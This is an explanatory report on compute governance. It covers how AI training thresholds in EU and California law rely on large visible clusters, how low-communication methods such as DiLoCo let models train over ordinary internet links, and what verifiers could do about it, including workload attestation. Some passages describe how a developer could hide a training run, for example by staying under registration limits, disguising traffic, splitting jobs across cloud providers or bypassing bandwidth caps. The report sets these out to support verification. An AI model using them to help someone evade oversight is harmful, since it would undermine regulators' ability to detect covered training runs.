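# Hardware attestation of AI training workloads as an answer to decentralised training

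## Why do rules on AI training rely on large, visible clusters of chips?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the chips and computation needed to build it. The European Union and California both use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which developers must take extra safeguards, and several proposals for international agreements would set limits in the same way. These rules rely on large training runs being hard to hide. Training one of the largest models has so far required many thousands of specialised chips with very fast links between them, usually in one conspicuous building. Newer methods let machines in different places train one model over ordinary internet connections. If those methods keep improving, regulators may need another way to detect large training runs, and one proposal is to get the evidence from the chips themselves.

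### Training and inference

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed set of rules for combining them with an input. The model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. Training finds good values for the weights. Inference uses the finished model to turn a prompt into an answer, without changing the weights.

Training proceeds in steps, often a million or more of them. In the forward pass the model takes a batch of text and predicts each next token, and the training program compares the predictions with the real tokens to get a single number for the error. The backward pass then works back through the same calculation to find, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of these sensitivities, one for each weight, is the gradient. Last comes the weight update,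 which moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each weight update. The cycle then repeats with the next batch. Inference needs only the forward pass.

Training and inference are less separate than they used to be. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how developers now give models a further round of training in reasoning. The model writes out many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule grades them, and the weights change only after that. Forward passes can outnumber backward passes by 1,000 to 1 in this phase, compared with one to one in pre-training, the main phase. Most of the machines involved run inference and need to send back only the attempts and their scores. Pre-training is the hardest phase to distribute,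 so the argument about clusters applies mostly to that phase.

### How much computation a training run takes

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers estimate the total for a training run with a short formula. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave the choice of method to the provider, but give this formula as an approximation for some large language models:

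C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The forward pass takes two, because it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because at every layer it has to calculate how the error depends on both the layer's weights and its inputs. The result for the inputs is then used in the calculation for the layer before. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their weights on every token. For models that use only some of their weights at a time, N should count only the active ones.

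Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

In its worked examples, the European Commission puts the peak speed of the NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, at 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes that a training run achieves half of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 400 years to do the job, and about 4,900 would need thirty days.

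### Why the chips sit together

Thousands of chips can train one model through data parallelism. Each chip, or small group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. These gradients differ, so the copies exchange and average them before updating any weights. Every copy then applies the same average, which keeps the copies identical. In ordinary training this exchange happens at every step. If the copies skip it, their weights diverge, and averaging the weights later gives a worse model.

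A gradient has one number for each weight, so at two bytes a number, every copy of the 70-billion-parameter model has to share about 140 gigabytes per step. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the standard link in a modern data centre at 400 gigabits per second or more, and a consumer internet connection at 100 megabits per second. Sending 140 gigabytes once takes about three seconds over the data-centre link and more than three hours over the consumer connection. With batches of 10 million tokens, the run has 1.5 million steps, so sending alone would take over 500 years on the consumer connection. A real cluster loses less than three seconds per step, because it has many links in parallel and overlaps sending with calculation. Kryś and colleagues give a less extreme example of training over the internet, in which each step takes four seconds of calculation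 and sixty seconds of synchronisation, so the chips do useful work only 6.25% of the time.

Limited memory is another reason to keep chips together. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory cannot hold the 140 gigabytes of weights in the example, let alone the gradients and other working data, so several chips have to share each copy and exchange intermediate results during every forward and backward pass. Rahman also mentions that staff can maintain all the hardware on one site, and that chips that share memory are more resilient when some of them fail.

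The resulting buildings are easy to spot. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. According to Rahman, nobody can hide a site this large, because its power consumption and footprint show up in grid data and satellite images.

### The thresholds in law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets the European threshold. A general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider then has at most two weeks to notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider may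 argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it.

California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman's summary, it requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and carries penalties of up to $1 million. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach 63% of the European threshold and about 6% of the Californian one. If it were trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would exceed the European threshold.

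Both thresholds still appear to be in force in late 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the change mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also amend the 10^25 figure as technology advances.

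US attempts to override state AI laws have so far consisted of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, could change that. It has the same 10^26 threshold and would bar states from imposing duties such as incident reporting on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). However, one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws survive.

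Neither threshold depends on where the chips are. Under the European guidelines, if a developer trains sets of weights separately and then merges them, the computation used for all of them counts towards the total. A run spread across a thousand small sites therefore falls under the AI Act just as a run in one data centre does, but the Act can't be enforced unless someone knows about the run.

Other rules have applied to the cluster itself. An American executive order of 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, covered cloud providers whose clusters exceeded 10^20 operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s) and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Machines on home broadband would not meet the networking threshold, so the order would not cover them however many there were. A treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues (2025) would set a much lower threshold,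 requiring registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

### What makes compute governable

Rules on AI training target compute, although the worry is about what models can do. Drawing on earlier work by Sastry, Heim and others, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties of compute that data, algorithms and finished models lack. Compute is detectable, because training needs physical facilities and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a state can use export controls and licences to keep advanced chips from a buyer, as the United States has tried to do with China since October 2022. It is also quantifiable, because FLOP are a measurable, if rough, proxy for capability.

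The proxy is loose and becomes looser over time. Ansari reports that the training computation of frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, and some researchers have already recommended that the EU move its threshold to 10^26. Detectability is also limited because it depends on size. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, a language model from 2022. That averages 150 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can match.

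For the largest sites, though, visibility does something beyond revealing that they exist. The European guidelines accept a second way to estimate a training run:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved

An outsider can estimate how many chips a building holds from its power supply or from purchase records. If the outsider also knows how long the building has been running, they can put a ceiling on C without the developer's help. This check is crude, but it makes it risky for the developer to grossly understate C. When the chips are spread across hundreds of unremarkable rooms, only their operator knows how many there are.

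Regulators rely on large, visible clusters because they have little other evidence of training runs. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check whether those figures are accurate or whether a developer has disclosed every relevant run. The EU asks providers to use their best judgement to estimate training compute within a margin of 30%. A provider could thus report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold of 10^25. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it can use these powers only on a provider whose model it knows about.

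### Distributed and decentralised training

A developer that spreads a training run over several places can still be noticed. Kryś and colleagues use the term "distributed training" for a run across physically distant pools of chips under one coordinating entity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, although neither company has published the distances involved. Developers do this mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity at a single location. Rahman cites a study that sketched such a run across 23 large data centres, with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and a total draw of 10 gigawatts. Satellites could still photograph each of those data centres.

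In the same paper, "decentralised training" means that a community contributes the chips and no central entity coordinates them. Kryś and colleagues write that no project had yet managed without any central control. The closest example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet on chips on different continents. The training relied on low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, which let copies of a model train for many steps between exchanges of data.

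Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralised training by who is in charge. For a verifier, meaning the regulator or foreign state that has to check an operator's claims, the size of the sites and the speed of the links matter more. Rahman studies a single well-funded developer that directs many small, unreported sites. Kryś and colleagues would have to call that distributed, as Rahman does, yet from the outside it looks much more like the volunteer network than like a few giant data centres. Below, "decentralised training" therefore means any run that trains one model on many scattered sites over ordinary internet links, whoever directs it, and "distributed training" means a run across a few large data centres.

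Decentralised training leaves part of compute governance intact. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change how developers can arrange their chips but not how many they need, so export controls still work. The total compute, measured in FLOP, is also unchanged. But outsiders can no longer observe that total, because no single site is large enough to attract attention, and an inspector who does find one may be unable to tell that it is part of a larger training run.

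Attestation might fill this gap. An attestation is a signed statement by a piece of hardware about its own identity or state, which a distant party can check. Workload attestation would extend this to the kind of computation a chip has run. At a small site, it would show whether the chips took part in training a model and how much they contributed, which satellite images and electricity bills cannot establish.

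## How little communication does large-scale training need?

Whether regulators need evidence from individual chips depends on how well large training runs work over ordinary internet links. Since 2023, researchers have reduced the communication needed by letting copies of a model train for many steps between exchanges and by shrinking the data sent in each exchange.

### How DiLoCo works

Most of this work builds on DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *DiLoCo* (2023). Training proceeds in rounds:

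1. Every node starts the round with the same weights.
2. Each node trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, known as inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from those it started with. The result is its outer gradient, or pseudo-gradient. It has one number for each weight and records how far the copy has moved, and in which direction.
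4. The nodes exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. Every node applies the average to the weights from the start of the round, and the next round begins from there.

If θ stands for the shared weights at the start of a round, θᵢ for the weights of node i after its inner steps, and k for the number of nodes, then:

average change Δ = (1/k) × sum over all nodes of (θ − θᵢ)

new θ = θ − (outer learning rate × Δ)

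With an outer learning rate of 1, the new weights are the average of all the copies. In the DiLoCo experiments, plain averaging performed poorly. Results were better with momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds to the current one.

In the main experiment, eight nodes trained a model of 150 million parameters with H = 500 and reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Ordinary data-parallel training with the same data and computation reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Longer gaps between communications let the copies drift further apart, but going from 50 inner steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Whether the nodes trained on similar text or on different kinds made hardly any difference to the final result.

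These models were small, with at most 400 million parameters, and adding nodes beyond eight brought little further improvement. *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source replication, trained a model across four countries on two continents. It found that DiLoCo is not always a substitute for ordinary data parallelism, because it uses computation less efficiently in runs with fewer steps.

### Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo

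The original method cuts average traffic but leaves the peak as high as before. After every H steps, all nodes send a full-sized update at once, and their chips wait for it to arrive. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes. They divided the model into fragments that are sent at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the nodes send one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. They let the nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit and blend in the result a few steps later. They also sent each number in 4 bits instead of 32.

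Models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained as two copies, performed about as well as models trained the ordinary way. The evidence on speed for larger models comes from a simulation, in which chips stayed busy 95% of the time with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second to achieve the same. The required bandwidth hardly grew between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, because the computation in each step grows faster with model size than the update does, leaving more time to send it.

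Streaming DiLoCo still makes every node keep pace with the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes that requirement. Each node trains at its own speed and regularly reports its progress to a central synchroniser. Once a minimum number of nodes have reported, the synchroniser waits a little longer for stragglers if there is time to spare, then merges what it has and sends the result back. Nodes that have processed more text count for more in the merge. A node that fails drops out and picks up the current weights when it returns. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips and frequent breakdowns, a run split into 16 nodes did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for an undivided run.

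Google has also tried the method on real hardware. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. Using two generations of chips running at different speeds did not harm the model. A dispersed run therefore doesn't need matching chips or reliable sites. However, Google's links were 20 to 50 times as fast as a 100-megabit connection.

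### A worked example

The 70-billion-parameter model's 16-bit update is 140 gigabytes, which takes more than three hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Rahman assumes by default that a developer can compress updates by a factor of 150. That would reduce the update to 0.93 gigabytes, which takes about 75 seconds to send at the same speed.

Compression on this scale works by leaving out most of the update. The best example is in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model of nearly the same size over the internet. The software cuts the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Every number sent takes 2 bits for its rough value and 12 bits for its position in the block. The node stores what it leaves out locally and adds most of it to the next update, so large changes are eventually sent.

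The cost per weight is then:

(64 × 14 bits) / 4,096 = 0.22 bits

For 70 billion weights, the compressed update is 1.9 gigabytes, which takes about two and a half minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. Lidin and colleagues report a compression ratio of more than 146, but that is correct only if the uncompressed numbers have 32 bits. Against a 16-bit update, the ratio is about 73, so a factor of 150 is roughly twice what they achieved.

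Either figure is workable if the inner steps take long enough. Suppose a node computes for 20 minutes and then spends two and a half minutes on the exchange. Its chips are busy 89% of the time, or almost all of the time if sending and computing overlap. If the node had to exchange even this compressed update at every step, sending would take over seven years for 1.5 million steps.

The example is most favourable for two nodes, because each node also has to download the updates from all the others. With 20 nodes, downloading 19 separate updates at 100 megabits per second takes 48 minutes. The developer then has to use longer rounds or faster connections, or have a server combine the updates and compress the result again before sending it out.

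### What developers have trained

Covenant-72B is the main evidence that training with little communication works at a substantial scale. The run began on 12 September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a post by the developers. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Rahman puts the computation at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and lists the run as the largest published one based on DiLoCo.

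Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did during the run, with an average of 17 contributing to each round. Each needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which by Rahman's chip figures amount to about 18 H100-equivalents, just above the registration threshold in the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues. Since the participants were strangers who earned rewards through a blockchain, the organisers had to check their work. A validator program applied a sample of the submitted updates to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. A participant whose update helped more on the other text received a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work.

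The finished model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023 on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distributed training. The comparison does rule out a severe penalty from distributed training at this size.

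The developers' timing figures need more caution. They report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% in INTELLECT-1, the earlier 10-billion-parameter run. They also say they assumed at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But with their compression settings one update is about 2 gigabytes. At those speeds, uploading it would take nearly two and a half minutes, and downloading 19 others would take ten. Perhaps the participants' links were faster than the stated limits. Even at those limits, the chips would have been busy about 60% of the time, and nearly always if the developers had overlapped computing with communication as Streaming DiLoCo does. The method would still have worked, but the 94.5% is weak evidence about what a 110-megabit connection can support.

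Some later projects have more parameters but did not use more training compute. The company Macrocosmos split a model of 100 billion parameters into 16 stages and placed each stage on a single chip, with three copies of the whole chain. In this arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, chips pass intermediate results along the chain, so no site has to hold the full model. Cruz's *Orion-100B*, the company's own account, reports that the system ran at about 65% of data-centre speed during its training phases. The company stopped the run to save money after roughly two days and 1.1 billion tokens, or about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, some 700 times less than Covenant-72B. The connections were much better than home broadband, with a median upload speed of 856 megabits per second. 0G, a vendor of decentralised computing, claims that its DiLoCoX method scales to 107 billion parameters, but presents it as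 a general framework and not as a finished model.

*Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, April 2026) described plans for a much bigger model on the network that had hosted Covenant-72B, after the team behind that model had left. BlockEden.xyz is a cryptocurrency company's blog, and a plan is weak evidence of what the network can do.

Covenant-72B is therefore the run to compare with the frontier in terms of computation, and it is far behind. It used about 5% of the European threshold and 0.5% of the Californian one. Rahman cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25, or about 44 and 140 times as much as Covenant-72B.

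### How far could volunteer networks grow?

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports an even wider gap. As of December 2025, the largest completed internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier training. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

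Epoch AI regards the technical problems as solvable. Adding nodes makes training modestly less efficient. Going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 nodes suggests that the run would need six times as much computation as a centralised one. Future runs could also combine compression, fragments and overlap much more fully than INTELLECT-1 did.

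Getting enough chips is the harder problem. Epoch AI uses two existing networks as yardsticks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have delivered about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin, the more generous yardstick, has a network representing about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site, enough for about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Volunteer training would run out of willing participants somewhere between these two scales, so Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised developers to reach the frontier this decade.

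That forecast is about communities and small companies that pool their hardware. A large company or a state that wanted to hide a training run wouldn't have to recruit anyone, since it could buy the chips. For such a developer the limits are money, efficiency and the risk of discovery, and Rahman's study is about the first two. (It also covers countermeasures, such as chip registries and rewards for whistleblowers.)

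### What would a hidden run cost?

Rahman built a simulator that estimates how much useful training a developer could get from small nodes joined by connections of 100 megabits per second. Every node stays within the 16 H100-equivalents that the treaty proposal would leave unregistered. The simulator starts with the operations the chips perform and multiplies them by an efficiency:

useful training = operations performed × η

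The efficiency η is the product of up to four factors:

- The interval between exchanges costs 2–10%. The simulator uses 1 − α × log10(H), where α shrinks as models get larger. For a model of 250 billion parameters α is about 0.05, so 50 inner steps leave about 91% of the value.
- Compression costs 1% at a ratio of 150, an estimate that Rahman takes from Covenant-72B.
- Divergence between copies is usually the largest loss. Copies that see different data can settle on different solutions, and the average of two good solutions may be worse than either, just as the midpoint between two valleys may be a hill. This factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, and falls as the number of copies grows.
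- If several nodes share one copy of the model, they also lose some accuracy from compressing the intermediate results they pass to one another.

A second adjustment, χ, accounts for the limited memory of small nodes. For a given amount of computation, one combination of model size and amount of training text works best, as Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 with a model named Chinchilla. Small nodes can't hold a model of the ideal size, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text, and the model learns less from each extra token. Multiplying the useful training by χ gives the amount of well-organised training in a single cluster that would produce an equally good model.

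| Target, in FLOP of useful training | Hardware cost | Efficiency η | Adjustment χ | Equivalent well-organised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 80% | 98% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 37% | 63% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 21% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

(The cheapest arrangement for the first target slightly overshoots it.)

Up to about 10^25 FLOP, evasion is cheap by the industry's standards. Beyond that, the cost rises much faster than the benefit. The third run costs over 120 times as much as the second but provides only about 3.3 times as much useful training. Its chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations (10^26 divided by the efficiency), about twelve times the 2.1 × 10^25 that a good data centre would need to match the resulting model. The run would be far above California's threshold of 10^26, but its model would be only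 about as good as one trained with GPT-4's budget. An evader could therefore break the rule more easily than train a frontier model.

Rahman thinks the quality adjustment is too harsh for moderate cases, because developers often choose smaller models to save on inference. That argument is weaker for the largest run, whose model is trained on 51 times the ideal amount of text for its size. The simulator also assumes the developer never runs out of fresh text, although the biggest runs would need more than anyone has gathered from the open web.

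The costs cover only hardware, and they also depend on training time, which is assumed to be 740 days. Rahman derives this limit from the idea that a run shouldn't last so long that a later one with better chips and methods would overtake it. That allows about two years if a treaty has slowed progress. At today's pace, the same formula gives four and a half months, and a developer would need at least five times as many chips to finish in that time. The low costs therefore assume strict limits on AI development, which would also give someone the strongest reason to hide a run.

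These estimates rest on a narrow range of experiments. The main efficiency factors come from models of at most 16 billion parameters with at most 16 copies. The simulator extrapolates from them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. For runs that split each copy across nodes, a more pessimistic assumption about compression cuts the value of a 2,000-node run by 49%. Rahman considers the conclusion that distributed training can cross the thresholds robust, but sees substantial uncertainty in the exact values above 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B supports that conclusion at around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. It provides little evidence about the most important factor, divergence among hundreds of copies, because it never merged more than 20.

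### When is communication negligible?

These methods can still generate a lot of traffic, though researchers sometimes call it negligible. Douillard and colleagues use that word for Streaming DiLoCo, which needs 1 to 5 gigabits per second in their own simulation. That is little compared with 300 gigabits per second, but it is 10 to 50 times the capacity of a 100-megabit connection. Covenant-72B's compression settings and timing imply that each participant sent about 130 gigabytes and fetched more than 2 terabytes a day.

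Communication would be negligible in a stricter sense if the nodes could train alone from start to finish and combine their results once, if necessary by mailing a disk. This would change the situation for a verifier, because the nodes would have no contact until the end, whereas nodes that use DiLoCo have to exchange data every few minutes or hours for months, however small the updates are.

DiLoCo reduces to a single exchange at the end of training if there is only one round and the nodes simply average their weights. Douillard and colleagues call this sub-optimal, and the longest gap they tested between exchanges was 2,000 steps in a run of 64,000. Copies that train separately until the end have the whole run to drift towards different solutions, so this is where averaging their weights raises the loss most.

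Branch-Train-Merge (2022) and FlexOlmo (2025) avoid averaging whole models that have diverged. Both start from a shared model that has already gone through ordinary training. Participants then train separate experts from it on different kinds of text, without communicating, and combine the experts afterwards. Someone still has to train the shared model first, which requires either a cluster or something like DiLoCo.

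A more radical idea is to train different layers of one model separately. In ordinary training this is impossible, because the backward pass needs the later layers to calculate the gradients for the earlier ones. Toth and Oprisa (2026) do it in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, a short paper from their company Spheroid Labs. They give each block of layers its own task, so no gradients have to be sent between blocks. The block receives the correct answer with random noise added, along with the preceding text, and has to recover the answer. Some blocks learn to deal with heavy noise and others with light noise, and at inference they run in sequence to turn pure noise into a prediction.

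On a small text dataset, the assembled model had a prediction error of 1.36, against about 1.32 for a similar model trained conventionally. Judging by its layer sizes, it had about 40 million parameters, roughly 1,800 times fewer than Covenant-72B. Training it still required communication, because several workers trained copies of the same block and averaged them. One test over the public internet transferred 15 gigabytes for a tiny model. In simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time. A developer could in principle avoid most of this traffic by assigning each block to a single worker, but then each block would learn from only that worker's computation.

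None of these methods has produced a model close to 10^25 FLOP without regular communication between sites. For the runs that existing thresholds cover, low-communication training is therefore the realistic threat, and training with negligible communication is still speculative. If training with negligible communication became practical, the law would hardly need to change, since the European guidelines already add up the computation used for models that a developer merges. Enforcement would be harder, because no traffic would connect the sites until the models were merged.

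## Why might limits on cluster size and bandwidth stop being enough?

If training a large model takes thousands of chips with fast links between them, then 16 chips on an office broadband connection can't be doing it. A verifier can establish this by counting the chips and checking their cables, without knowing what they compute. This inference gets weaker as training needs less communication between chips. If training needed almost none, any chip anywhere could contribute to a large run, and a verifier could learn almost nothing about how chips are used from how they are grouped and connected. The verifier would then need evidence of what each chip computes, and workload attestation is one way to get it.

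The case for workload attestation therefore depends on how much communication decentralised training needs. Cluster registration, the search for hidden data centres, internet traffic monitoring and limits on the links between chips all rely on chips being grouped together, but they stop working at very different levels of communication.

### Registering clusters

The most detailed registration rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Member states would have 120 days to move every "covered chip cluster" into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. They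 would also keep a register of the chips, including their serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days.

The rule applies to any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they meet any of these conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between the machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

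Scher and colleagues chose limits that ordinary people wouldn't exceed by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and hardly any internet connection outside a data centre reaches 25 gigabits per second. The limits also have to keep unregistered hardware too slow for a banned run. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

That calculation assumes the 16 chips work alone. In Rahman's simulator, the cheapest way to exceed 10^24 FLOP within about two years takes two nodes of 16 H100s each, using faster 8-bit arithmetic. Exceeding 10^25 takes 34 nodes of a related chip. These nodes exchange updates at 100 megabits per second, 1/250 of the treaty's limit.

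The treaty already prohibits such a run, because the third condition has no minimum speed. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that an operator whose node was discovered could deny doing anything prohibited. An inspector can check the first two conditions by counting chips and examining cables, but the third depends on what the chips compute, so enforcing it already requires the kind of evidence that workload attestation would provide. MIRI has since added a limit on memory, which makes evasion more expensive but doesn't show what a node below the limit is doing.

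Scher and colleagues think chips could stay where they are, instead of being consolidated, if verifiers could monitor them remotely. They expect that monitoring hardware able to withstand covert tampering by a state will take another two to five years to develop.

### Searching for sites and watching traffic

Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000. Smaller sites are hard to identify by their power consumption. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and most data-centre power goes to work other than AI. A state could therefore spread 100,000 chips across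 20 unremarkable sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state would do this even if it made the training run 30% more expensive.

Twenty large sites could have fast fibre links between them, so hiding this way doesn't require very low communication. With slower links, the sites can be much smaller. At the same power per chip, a node of 16 H100s draws about 19 kilowatts, as much as 18 homes.

Internet traffic might reveal a run that satellites miss. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, so a monitor can see only its volume and routing. Rahman estimates that a developer could exceed 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second at each node, which is below the average American household connection's 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads. The nodes could also vary their sending rate, pause at irregular intervals and route data through intermediate servers, all without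 slowing the training. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and that an operator could lengthen the interval to obscure any pattern.

Covenant-72B's training traffic was more conspicuous, with each participant downloading at an average of at least 185 megabits per second and uploading at about 12. A single developer could cut downloads to about the level of uploads by merging the updates on a server, so the heavy traffic came from the design of that network and not from low-communication training itself. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very ineffective against both states and private evaders, but says it needs more research.

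An evader could also rent the chips. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run into smaller jobs at several cloud providers. Each provider could check how much data a job sends and to which addresses, but would see only its own share of the run unless the providers pooled their information.

Decentralised training is hard to stop as well as hard to detect. Authorities can stop a run in a single data centre by cutting the power, but in the peer-to-peer networks that Kryś and colleagues describe, no central machine controls the run. When some machines drop out, the rest reorganise and carry on, and replacements get what they need from their peers. No project has fully achieved this, but Decoupled DiLoCo already lets a centrally directed run survive the loss of individual nodes. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to coordinate their visits across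 a suspected network rather than inspect one site at a time. They can only do this if they know which sites belong to the network.

### Limiting the links between chips

An interconnect limit works inside facilities that the verifier knows about. It caps the data rate between groups of chips at a level that allows inference but makes large-scale training too slow. Kulp and colleagues proposed an early version in 2024, the "Fixed Set", in which manufacturers would build chips that can communicate at high speed only within a small, pre-authorised group. Rahman writes that this would block the exchanges that DiLoCo depends on. But DiLoCo needs so little bandwidth that this is true only if the remaining link to outside chips is very slow.

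Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the networking equipment instead, so that it also works with existing chips. Inspectors and security cameras would monitor the equipment for tampering. Each group of chips, called a pod, would have fast links inside and a slow link to everything else. This suits inference because copies of a model that answer different users don't need to communicate with one another, so each pod only has to receive and send text.

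Their example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on pods of 128 H100s:

- In ordinary training, each pod sends and receives about 810 gigabytes of gradients per step. At 6.2 seconds per step, that is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
- In inference, a pod reads at most about 40,000 tokens per second. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. That makes 85 kilobytes per second.

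Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Scher and Thiergart then assume that an evader exchanges updates 100 times less often and compresses each one 100-fold, which lowers the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 megabit per second. Inference would still fit within that cap, but even the low-communication training run would take about 100 times as long.

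Pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds different layers of the model, is also slow under this cap. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a pod could pass on 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Llama's actual training processed about 2.6 million per second.

The bandwidth cap doesn't work if the pod has another connection that bypasses it. A hidden 5G device could provide around 500 megabits per second, so Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

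### A prototype on four chips

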